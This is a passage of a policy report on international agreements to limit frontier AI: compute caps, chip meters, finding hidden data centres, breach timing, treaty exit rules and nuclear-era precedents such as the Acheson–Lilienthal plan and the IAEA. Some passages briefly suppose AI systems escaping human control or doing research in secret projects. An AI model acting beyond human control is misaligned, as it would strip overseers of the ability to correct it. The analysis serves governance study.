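A few people working quietly would be much harder to catch. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind two leading models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. About half of these methods had been developed with less computing power than eight H100s, which is half of what the draft treaty would let anyone own without registering it. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to find out which were useful, but they could make a lot of progress before anyone noticed. If AI systems take over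 the research, a rival's spies may also be unable to detect it by noticing that scientists have gone missing.

### What engineers still have to build

Ansari finds that the tools a treaty most needs are the least developed. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its operations and cannot be secretly altered. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's own software. In one proposed design, thousands of tiny circuits, taking up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors, would each check for a valid licence and stop the chip when its allowance ran out. In another, a separate processor in a sealed case would monitor everything that went into and out of the chip.

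Neither design exists as a working product, so estimates of how long each would take are guesses. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such a meter, and four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. That makes about five and a half to eight years from the start of work. Scher and colleagues allow two to five years for development, but think engineers could then fit the controls to existing chips in one or two years, provided that inspectors already knew where the chips were. Their total is three to seven years.

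Ansari argues that a meter does not have to resist every attack if tampering leaves a mark that inspectors can find, as it does on the seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear material. That standard is reasonable when inspectors return often and a broken seal brings a quick response, but it is less reassuring if a government needs only one undisturbed training run.

Checking for banned research would also require new tools. Scher describes a program that would scan all of a developer's code and report only whether it contained banned research, so inspectors would not learn the developer's trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the program had scanned all the code and that the developer had not manipulated its result. Testing finished models could help, because a model that performs much better than its declared training would explain suggests that someone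 used a banned method.

Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, also find in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026) that the available methods vary in maturity. They group the methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also discuss how to turn broad aims into claims that can be checked. For example, inspectors can check a promise that no run in a certain building will exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, but not a promise to develop AI responsibly.

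They want the two countries to be able to trust the research that produces these tools, because neither government would rely on a meter that the other had designed alone. The general idea has drawn some interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can prove facts about a system to outsiders without revealing its data. But Shih and colleagues say that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities. Their study suggests that experts can cooperate, but it is not evidence that either government would open its data centres.

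### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of compute into three tasks: finding hidden chips, tracking new ones and making sure registered ones obey the rules. They define the enforcement breaking point as the amount of compute at which a policy stops working. As algorithms improve, a cheater needs less compute and can use a smaller site, until the site is too small for inspectors to find.

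The search for hidden chips is expected to fail first. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the special memory they need. Registered chips are already monitored, and inspectors can have the power cut if they suspect a breach.

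The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to exceed two possible caps. The lower cap is from the MIRI draft, and the higher is the largest that Koopmanschap and Barten found in the proposals they compared. The times assume, as the draft does, that each H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

| Size of site, in H100s | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
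|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | Fits in a shipping container | 4 months | 320 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s could exceed the lower cap in little more than a day. Even the draft's fast procedure could not stop a training run that short, so inspectors would have to find the chips before anyone used them. But a system trained just above this cap would probably be less capable than many that already exist. A rival would care more about how soon the violator could build a dangerous system, and nobody knows how much compute that would take.

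Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. A cheat willing to train for a year would need about 32,000 H100s. If better algorithms cut the required compute to a third every year, a cheat that starts a year from now would need about 11,000, one that starts in three years would need 1,200, and one that starts in five years would need 130. Soon after the first year, the project would be too small for satellites to find reliably, and in five years it would nearly fit in a shipping container. If a dangerous system needed ten times as much compute, this would happen about two years later.

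A successful ban on research would slow the decline. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress also slowed to a tenth of its former rate, a cheat would wait ten years for savings that now take one. However, progress might not slow as much as effort, especially if AI systems did the work of the researchers who had stopped. A single discovery as important as the transformer would also bring the breaking point almost two years nearer, at today's rate of progress.

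A secret project may also weaken over time. If inspectors could track every new chip, the project would have only the chips it hid before the treaty began. AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years, so the hidden stock would shrink unless its owner used it sparingly. The first few years would therefore be the most dangerous, and inspecting factories would be at least as important as searching for hidden sites.

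The figure of 10,000 H100s comes mainly from one analysis of public satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their paper also does not cover how long other countries would take to respond after discovery.

### A timing example

A party that breaks an AI treaty gains ground until its rival can respond, so it matters how long the rival takes both to detect the breach and to act on it. For comparison, Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months.

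Suppose that both countries have stopped and one of them starts again in secret. The cheat progresses as fast as it did before the treaty. The other country makes no progress until it discovers the breach and then spends four months getting its own project running. How long discovery takes depends on the kind of breach. Inspectors on site might notice a banned run within days. If a government moved registered chips to a secret site, the loss might not show until the next update of the register, up to three months later. For a site that was hidden from the beginning, the assumption here is that a whistleblower reveals it after a year.

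| Breach | Detection lag | Lag plus response time | Position if China cheats | Position if the United States cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned run in a data centre with inspectors | Days | 4 months | China 3 months behind | United States 11 months ahead |
| Registered chips moved to a secret site | 3 months | 7 months | Level | United States 14 months ahead |
| Site hidden from the beginning | 12 months | 16 months | China 9 months ahead | United States 23 months ahead |

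The American lead gives the United States a safety margin. China could overtake it through a breach only if detection and response together took more than seven months. China has no such margin, because any American breach would widen the existing gap. On these figures, China has more reason than the United States to insist on strict inspections, even though it has historically been more reluctant to accept them.

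Whether a lead decides the contest depends on how far away a decisive system is. Suppose that when the treaty began, the United States was twelve months of work from one and China was nineteen. If the United States had a hidden site from the start, it would finish four months before China could respond. If China had the hidden site instead, it would still be three months from finishing when the United States responded. If both countries were three years from a decisive system, the other side would have time to respond in every case in the table.

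These results depend heavily on the assumed speed. A secret project with fewer chips and people might go at half the speed, in which case China would be only one month ahead after sixteen months. If AI systems did most of the research and doubled the speed, China would finish the nineteen months of work in nine and a half months, long before anyone responded. The other side would then lose two months of progress for each month that detection was delayed.

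The assumption of a year's detection lag may also be too hopeful. Outsiders took about six years to report the secret emissions of CFC-11, and the Soviet biological weapons programme lasted nearly twenty years. Large data centres are easier to detect than germs, but once a breach needs only a thousand chips, those older cases may be a better guide to the lag. The seven-month gap is also uncertain because it is based on a comparison of the countries' models, which could miss unpublished work.

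Four months is a fair guess for how long a response would take, but it could easily be wrong. The draft would leave existing data centres standing, so a country with its chips and staff ready might restart within weeks. A country whose researchers had found other jobs might need longer than four months, as the United States did when it resumed nuclear testing in the atmosphere. Keeping a team ready would shorten the response and make cheating less attractive to rivals. But it would also make it easier for that country to cheat, and a rival might not believe the team was only a precaution. Sabotage could stop a secret project sooner than other countries could match it by racing, but it would risk war.

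### When and how the limits should end

Before signing, governments would want to know how a halt could end. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found none with a specific test for when its purpose had been achieved and it could end. The treaties mostly set out how a dissatisfied member could leave.

The MIRI draft would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest signs of this, such as a record of several years in which researchers had solved the problems of keeping AI systems under control. Until then, the technical body would have models from the permitted range tested to learn how capable a system that amount of compute could now produce, and it could then propose a different cap. But either the United States or China could veto a change, so one worried government could keep the limits in place indefinitely.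 Either government could also stop the technical body from lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and looks for four properties in it. It should be accurate, meaning that it is met once the risk has fallen and not before. It should leave governments enough sovereignty that they would rather stay in the treaty than break it. Everyone should be able to verify whether it has been met, and it should resemble conditions that earlier treaties have used successfully.

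These aims conflict. A condition such as "no serious accident for three years" would be fairly easy to verify but a poor measure of the danger of a more powerful system. A panel of scientists might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with it or resent losing control of the decision. Companies with money at stake would also try to satisfy any condition on paper. Finke considers a case in which China and the NATO countries sign, and fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A government that feared AI less would probably care more about its sovereignty.

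He recommends a fixed period. Members would set up a new organisation at the start, and at the end of the period it would specify the conditions under which development could safely continue. No one could dispute the date, and many treaties have used time limits. Members would also not have to agree on the science before signing, when they would know least about it.

A fixed period has drawbacks as well. If developers expected the limits to end, they could stockpile chips and prepare large training runs for the first day afterwards. Everyone with an interest in the decision would also know when to put pressure on governments. If the limits expired unless the members voted to extend them, one refusal could restart the race, whereas in the MIRI draft one refusal would prolong the halt. Governments that fear a permanent halt will prefer automatic expiry, and those that fear AI more will prefer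 the MIRI rule. Finke's new organisation is a compromise, but it would need its members' trust, and he leaves open what should happen if a major power rejected its conditions.

A member might also want to leave early. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause unless all the others agree, the parties meant to allow it, or the treaty's nature implies such a right. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify withdrawal, within strict limits. Finke thinks an AI treaty should expressly allow withdrawal, but only after extraordinary events, which the member would have to describe, as under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. This would not prevent disputes, as the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from that treaty.

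Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on how quickly a country outside the treaty could build a data centre. Such a country might be far behind, then acquire enough chips for a training run at the cap and start building. The fastest data centre so far took about four months to build, so if members had to give much longer notice, they would still be bound when the outsider finished. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study require longer notice, with four months at the 28th percentile.

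This reasoning does not apply to a member that leaves to race the others. The remaining members would want as much warning as possible, and four months is barely enough to build one data centre at record speed. In Finke's own figures, the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site takes a year. Notice also helps little if the departing country has already prepared in secret, as the Soviet Union had before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

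The MIRI draft is meant to limit how much a member could prepare while still in the treaty. The council could cap the world's yearly production of AI chips, and both its members would have to approve any sale of the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues particularly want to prevent a country from joining, building up a chip industry and then leaving. Smaller stocks of chips would give the remaining members more time to respond than a longer notice period would, because they would also slow down a country that ignored the notice period.

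## Whether states would give a joint authority power

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed handing the whole technology to an international body. No leading state has since offered a joint authority so much power over a dangerous technology. In November 1945 the American, British and Canadian leaders had declared that there was no defence against the bomb and that no country could keep a monopoly on it. Two months later the American Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which asked five consultants to work out a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the scientific knowledge.

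### Owning the dangerous work

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues rejected a scheme in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. Uranium mines, refineries and reactors can be used for either power or bombs. If every country could lawfully run them, inspectors would have to guess what each government intended, and a government could prepare legally for years before switching to weapons. Each government would also want to get as close to a bomb as the rules allowed, in case its rivals did. Barnard and colleagues wrote that this rivalry made inspection "unworkable as a sole means of control" (reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

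The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking dangerous nuclear activities away from states. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium, run the plants that made bomb material and do the research on atomic explosives. States and companies could still do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Inspection would become much simpler, because any uranium mine outside the Authority would be a breach, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also do the leading research, so its staff would know what a secret project looked like.

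The consultants thought a government might one day seize the plants on its territory, so they wanted the Authority to spread its plants among countries. If one country seized its plants, the others would know at once that a race had begun and would have plants of their own. The plan relied on this early warning and on leaving no country far behind, and it specified no punishment. That makes it closer to Hume's self-enforcing agreements than to Hobbes's sovereign.

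The United States would share its secrets in stages, with the details of building a bomb coming last. The consultants acknowledge, in the part of *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* published separately as Oppenheimer (1946), that any of this knowledge could speed up a rival's bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the facts needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable country one year out of five. If the talks collapsed early, the United States would therefore lose at most about a fifth of its lead. It could also go on making bombs after the Authority had opened, and the consultants set no date for it to stop.

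### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946 and added terms of his own. Violators would face swift and certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of those it had until the controls and punishments were working.

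Acheson thought the clause on punishment added nothing, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the treaty said. He also thought it was dangerous, because it gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse the treaty. But Baruch saw little value in a promise without a penalty, as Hobbes would have.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later, in an address that the International Panel on Fissile Materials lists under 19 June. He proposed the opposite order: states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. Committees would then study how to share scientific knowledge and ensure compliance, and the veto would remain.

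The United States and the Soviet Union each asked the other to act first. Under Baruch's terms, the Soviet Union would open its territory while the United States still had bombs, and under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

On 30 December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor in Moscow five days earlier. In 1947 the Soviet government offered to accept periodic inspections, but it still rejected international ownership. It vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested a bomb in August 1949.

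### Why the plan failed

Historians disagree about whether better terms could have worked. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon* (1980), stresses how much American officials wanted to keep the advantage the bomb gave them. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), argues that Stalin was determined to have his own bomb. Barton Bernstein concluded in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other demanded.

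Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, which supports Holloway. But a government that hoped to bargain would also have wanted leverage, so the order does not show what Stalin might have accepted. He had good reasons to dislike Baruch's version. Most members of the United Nations then voted with the United States, so an authority without a veto would have answered to a pro-American majority. Its foreign managers would also have run Soviet mines and seen inside a closed country still weak from the war. Coe and Vaynman find this danger behind many refused inspections.

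American fears were just as real. Few senators would have voted to destroy the bombs on trust, and in August 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Bernstein's explanation therefore seems the most convincing, since it fits both governments' conduct without assuming that either was insincere.

An authority over frontier AI would face the same obstacles. The leading state would have to give up its lead, the state behind it would have to stop trying to catch up, and each would want the other to go first. Neither would accept a voting rule that let the other's friends outvote it, and both would worry about what inspectors or foreign managers might see.

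### What states accepted instead

In December 1953 President Eisenhower revived international control in a much weaker form by offering to share civilian nuclear technology. Governments agreed on the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1956, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) gave it most of its inspection work from 1970. States kept their own mines and reactors, which Barnard and colleagues had advised against. The agency does own a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, enough to load about one large reactor, for countries whose suppliers fail to deliver.

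Under the NPT, the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the permanent members of the Security Council) may keep their weapons but promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, which the more advanced members promise to help them get. They also gain some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs. Since 1992 the main exporters have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a country that does not put all its nuclear material under inspection, although they made an exception for India in 2008.

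Each state declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the declaration with measurements, seals and cameras. For material that is nearly ready for use in a weapon, they aim to notice within about a month if enough for one bomb goes missing, which is eight kilograms for plutonium. For many years they inspected only declared sites. After the Gulf War of 1991, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. The agency then wrote an additional agreement that opens more places to inspectors. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but joining is voluntary.

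The agency's board has 35 members, none with a veto, and decides by majority whether to report a state to the Security Council. This arrangement avoided the quarrel of 1946 because the strongest states kept their weapons and their veto in the Council. The United States and China voluntarily let inspectors into some of their civilian plants.

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy thought possible by the 1970s. Three of the nine, India, Israel and Pakistan, never joined the NPT. The treaty probably helped limit the spread, but its effect is hard to measure because many members never wanted a bomb, and American alliances protected other countries that might otherwise have built one.

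### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. The inspectors' samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it declared. When the agency asked to see two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it gave the three months' notice required for withdrawal. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. That deal broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had served the rest ten years earlier. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

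Inspectors had spotted the problem some fourteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test, so late detection does not explain the failure to prevent it. An attack on North Korea would have risked artillery fire on Seoul, the South Korean capital, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The Security Council, with Russian and Chinese votes, imposed sanctions after the test and tightened them several times. North Korea kept its weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

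Iran stayed in the NPT but hid some of its nuclear work. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich less uranium and accept closer inspection, and other governments lifted most of the sanctions. The deal prevented permanent members from using their veto to block the return of sanctions. If a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

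The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran then gradually exceeded them. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites nine days after that. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency. In September 2025 France, Germany and Britain used the reversed veto to restore the sanctions, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Iran remained a member of the NPT, but by November inspectors still could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium it had enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

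In both cases, the agency did the work governments had given it, but the governments could not agree on how to respond to its findings. The Iranian case also shows that an authority cannot guarantee the rewards it offers states for accepting inspection. A state that opened its data centres to inspectors in return for chips would depend on the countries that sold the chips, and a later government in one of those countries might stop the sales.

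### The main designs for frontier AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes four kinds of body. A commission would build agreement among scientists on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check that they did. A collaborative of governments and companies would develop AI, or buy access to it, for countries that would otherwise go without. A safety project would give researchers the computing power and access to models to study how to make AI safe. Ansari notes that each has precedents among existing organisations.

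Robert Trager and colleagues, also in 2023, proposed a body that would certify whole countries. Its members would limit trade with countries that failed certification. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in the same year that only a single multinational project be allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, suggested in 2025 that an AI project could use Intelsat, the consortium that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, as a model.

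Most of these proposals describe what a body would do in more detail than how it would vote, so the table gives the voting rule of an existing body that works in a similar way.

| Design | Members and voting | What members gain | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific commission | Nearly all states; consensus, as in the United Nations climate panel | Evidence they can all accept | Nothing |
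| Governance organisation | Most states; one vote each, as in the aviation agency's assembly | Common rules and help in applying them | Little, unless others attach a penalty |
| Collaborative | Governments and companies; seats for donors, recipients and industry, as in the vaccine alliance Gavi | Access to AI they could not afford | It has to buy or build its own |
| Safety project | States that pay; one vote each, as in CERN, the European physics laboratory | Shared research, computing power and expertise | It is left out of the work |
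| Certification | States that meet the standards; consensus, as in the Financial Action Task Force | Trade in AI products and chips | It loses that trade |
| Single joint project | Ideally all leading states; one vote each, as in CERN | A share in the only frontier system | The others try to stop its own frontier work |
| Intelsat-style consortium | The leading state and its partners; votes in proportion to investment | Use of the system and a share of the income | It becomes a customer or builds a rival |

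The commission, the collaborative and the safety project would face few of the obstacles of 1946, because no leading state would have to stop anything. None of the three could restrain a developer, but they could still help. A commission might persuade governments that the danger is greater than they thought, which would make restraint more attractive, and a safety project would benefit from research that rivals have little reason to hide.

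### An inspectorate for AI

Haydn Belfield proposes copying the nuclear arrangements fairly closely. In Ansari's summary, Belfield's plan combines national rules based on compute, an international agency like the IAEA, an agreement on chips like the NPT, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies to build frontier AI. Members of the chip agreement could receive chips if they accepted inspection, much as the NPT ties reactors to safeguards.

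Offering chips to states that open their laboratories to inspection would appeal most to countries that cannot make advanced chips. The IAEA, too, mainly inspects states that are behind. But in frontier AI, the two leading states most need restraining. The United States already designs the best chips, and China is trying to become independent of foreign suppliers, so the offer would give neither a strong reason to accept inspection. Such an agency could keep a third country from joining the race without changing the race between the United States and China.

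AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects more broadly to the comparison with nuclear technology. It argues that because AI is useful for almost everything, the comparison leads people to expect too much control over how models spread, and to think too much about weapons and too little about prosperity. This is a good argument against rationing ordinary AI, but a weaker one against limiting the largest training runs, which only a few organisations can carry out.

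*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty that begins with a ban on systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulation of those above 10²¹. States would report their own large stocks of chips, tell the Security Council about suspected breaches, and meet every year in Geneva to review the limits. They would promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating an agency to enforce these rules. If created, the agency would adjust the limits and do its own research on powerful AI, and it could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

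In 1946 Gromyko also proposed a ban first and the means of checking it later, and the leading country would probably object again. An American government would have to stop its own developers before it had inspectors in China. Its position would be a little better than it was then, because its satellites can now find many large data centres. But if it reported a Chinese breach to the Security Council, China could veto any response.

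*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of a developer's models, security and management above a certain amount of compute. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Because the treaty would not halt development at once, the leading state could sign it without giving up its lead, which removes one of the obstacles of 1946.

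States would argue again about who goes first when an audit went badly. Suppose the network found that an American model was too dangerous but that a slightly weaker Chinese one was not. Pausing the American model would let China catch up, and the United States would suspect that some members had voted for the pause for that reason. Both governments would want a veto over decisions about their own companies. The institutes are also parts of national governments. A network could pause an American developer only if American law required the company to obey, and Congress could repeal that law.

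### Standards backed by trade

The International Civil Aviation Organization, created by a 1944 treaty, is a gentler model. Its council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds majority, and a state that cannot follow one must tell the other members. The organisation audits national regulators but cannot ground an aircraft. Member states impose the penalties. The United States, for example, bars airlines from opening new routes there if their home regulator falls below the standards. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* recommends aviation as a precedent because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life, whereas governments restricted nuclear technology from the beginning.

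Trager and colleagues would back such standards more strongly, with trade restrictions. The organisation they propose would certify countries whose governments properly supervised the AI developers on their territory. Certified countries would refuse imports that contained or depended on AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them the chips and other materials needed to make AI. Similarly, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks everywhere become wary of dealing with them.

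This design avoids the dispute over the veto, because each country decides what it will buy and no council has to authorise punishment. It also leaves ownership with states. Inspectors would see less, because they would examine regulators more than laboratories. The penalty is outcasting, or exclusion from trade, and few governments could afford to cut off trade with the United States or China.

Trager and colleagues deliberately cover only civilian AI, because states would be much less willing to let an outside body supervise their armed forces. That makes agreement easier but leaves a gap, since a government could move a banned training run into a military laboratory. In 1946 Barnard and colleagues tried to close this kind of gap by putting their Authority in charge of the dangerous activities, whatever the activities' purpose.

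Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose starting without the United States and China. According to PYMNTS's summary, *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with members of the European Union, would open their combined markets only to companies that accepted independent audits and tested their systems before release. This scheme could begin sooner than the others because it doesn't need the consent of either leading state.

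A joint authority run by middle powers would influence products more than research. A company could test the model it sold in Tokyo and São Paulo while training a more dangerous one for internal use. The middle powers could close this gap by auditing everything the company develops, but its home government might treat the audit as an attempt to learn its secrets. The threat to shut companies out of these markets also has to be believable. If the companies withdrew, local businesses would lose tools that their competitors elsewhere still had, and they would press their governments to give way.

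### One shared project

A single project would be the closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority. All advanced development would happen inside it, and any large training run elsewhere would be a breach. Members would no longer race one another and could go as slowly as safety required. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) call this an international monopoly and compare it with a regime to stop AI from spreading and one based on verification. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible.

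The project would also face the difficulties of 1946, and some would be worse. The American government owned its atomic laboratories and could have transferred them, but private companies own most of today's frontier AI. The government would have to buy them out or compel them, probably against strong opposition in Congress and the courts.

Acheson's committee could plan to share secrets over several years because it thought the United States was about five years ahead of any rival. If American developers are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, as Finke reports, there is less time to share in stages. Sharing their methods with Chinese colleagues might use up the whole lead before either side knew whether the project would last. But a country with a short lead also has less to lose by joining. A government that expected its rival to catch up within a year anyway might prefer to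 trade its lead for a vote in the authority while the lead still mattered.

Barnard and colleagues proposed to protect their Authority against seizure by spreading its plants around the world. A government that took over a plutonium plant would still have needed time to make bombs, and other countries would have had plants too. But a trained AI system is a set of files that an insider could copy in hours, and a government might take a copy without anyone noticing. Spreading the data centres would not help much unless the project also encrypted the system and divided the keys among several members, so that no single government could run a stolen copy.

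Voting rules would be hard to agree on. Every member state has one vote in CERN's council, which is acceptable partly because particle physics gives no country power over another. If thirty countries had one vote each in the only project allowed to build superintelligence, the United States and China could both be outvoted on decisions of great importance to them. If each had a veto, either could block the release or shutdown of a system. Stalin objected to a majority that leaned towards America, and it is hard to think of a group of countries that both Washington and Beijing would now regard as neutral.

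### A consortium led by the strongest member

Intelsat began in 1964 with an agreement that openly favoured the leader. The United States had the best satellite technology, and the American company Comsat received 61 per cent of the shares and votes. Major decisions needed the support of Comsat and of other members holding at least 12.5 per cent. Comsat could therefore block any decision, but it needed partners to make a major one.

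Intelsat's members received a worldwide telephone and television network years before they could have built one, and a share of its income. They also had to consult Intelsat before setting up competing international systems. The first agreement was temporary. The permanent one, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40 per cent of the votes on the board. By then the United States, which had once dominated the organisation, had agreed to a smaller share of power.

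An AI consortium on this pattern would require much less of the leader than Baruch's plan did. American companies could do most of the work, and the United States would keep the largest vote. Its partners could contribute money, as well as chips and chipmaking machines, which come mainly from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. They would gain access to systems they could not build alone and some influence over safety. The promise to renegotiate the votes after a few years would give them a reason to accept unequal votes at the start. The consortium might also slow the race among its companies, since their governments would share one project.

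The weakness of the Intelsat model is that a rival state may stay outside it. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat, and in 1971 it founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies. Having two satellite networks did little harm, but two AI consortiums, each afraid that the other would win, would have the same reasons to cut corners as two countries. China could join as a partner, but it would be very unlikely to accept a permanent minority vote in an American project, and the United States would be very unlikely to offer it more. The model is therefore a plausible way for the United States to share power with its allies, but a poor way to reach an agreement with China.

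### Whether 2026 is different from 1946

The American law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Their companion article in Just Security, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), discusses how to govern it. If they are right about the payoffs, the race is an assurance game. But many officials in 1946 also believed that both sides would be safer without an arms race, and they could not agree on who should disarm first or who should judge compliance. A common interest in restraint may be enough for governments to promise to hold back, but they need further reasons to let an authority overrule them.

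In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher suggests that agreement may be easier to reach on superintelligence than on the bomb, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would also kill the people who built it. Stalin had no such reason to fear his own bomb, which gave him an advantage over his enemies. The argument would not sway a government that believes its own engineers can keep control.

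Distrust, however, has changed little. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, claim that China favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not, as they say happened with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles. They are right that the two legal systems would not restrain their governments equally. But nobody can know what China intends to do under a treaty that does not exist, and their argument supports demanding inspectors at least as well as it supports refusing to sign.

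The two leading states in AI are also more evenly matched than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Those two countries first agreed to limit their strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up and a freeze would no longer leave it permanently behind. A gap of months in AI might allow a similar bargain, but it also gives each side more hope of winning.

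The veto would remain, and the reversed version in the Iranian deal may be the most useful precedent. An AI treaty could make shared benefits, such as chip sales or access to each other's markets, lapse every year unless both the United States and China voted to renew them. Either country could punish the other by withholding its vote, without anyone's permission, and neither would have to submit to a majority. This would be far less than Baruch wanted. It would also work only while each country needed something from the other, and both are trying to reduce that dependence.

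## What governments have agreed on frontier AI so far

Governments have signed treaties about AI, set up bodies to study it and made public promises to each other. Many of these promises create no legal duty, and none limits how capable a system a developer may build.

| Instrument | Who is in it | Legally binding? | What it obliges members to do | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Yes, for states that approve it | Cooperate on standards and access to AI | No penalty among its announced functions |
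| Council of Europe convention | Signatories include the European Union, Britain and the United States | Yes, for those that ratify it | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from misuse of AI | Discussion among members |
| European Union's AI Act | 27 states | Yes | Make developers of the largest models assess and reduce serious risks | Fines on the developer |
| United Nations panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | No | Nothing | Nothing |
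| Network of national AI institutes | Ten founders, including the United States but not China | No | Nothing; joint tests are voluntary | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | No | Meet, and warn each other of incidents | Nothing |

### The organisation in Shanghai

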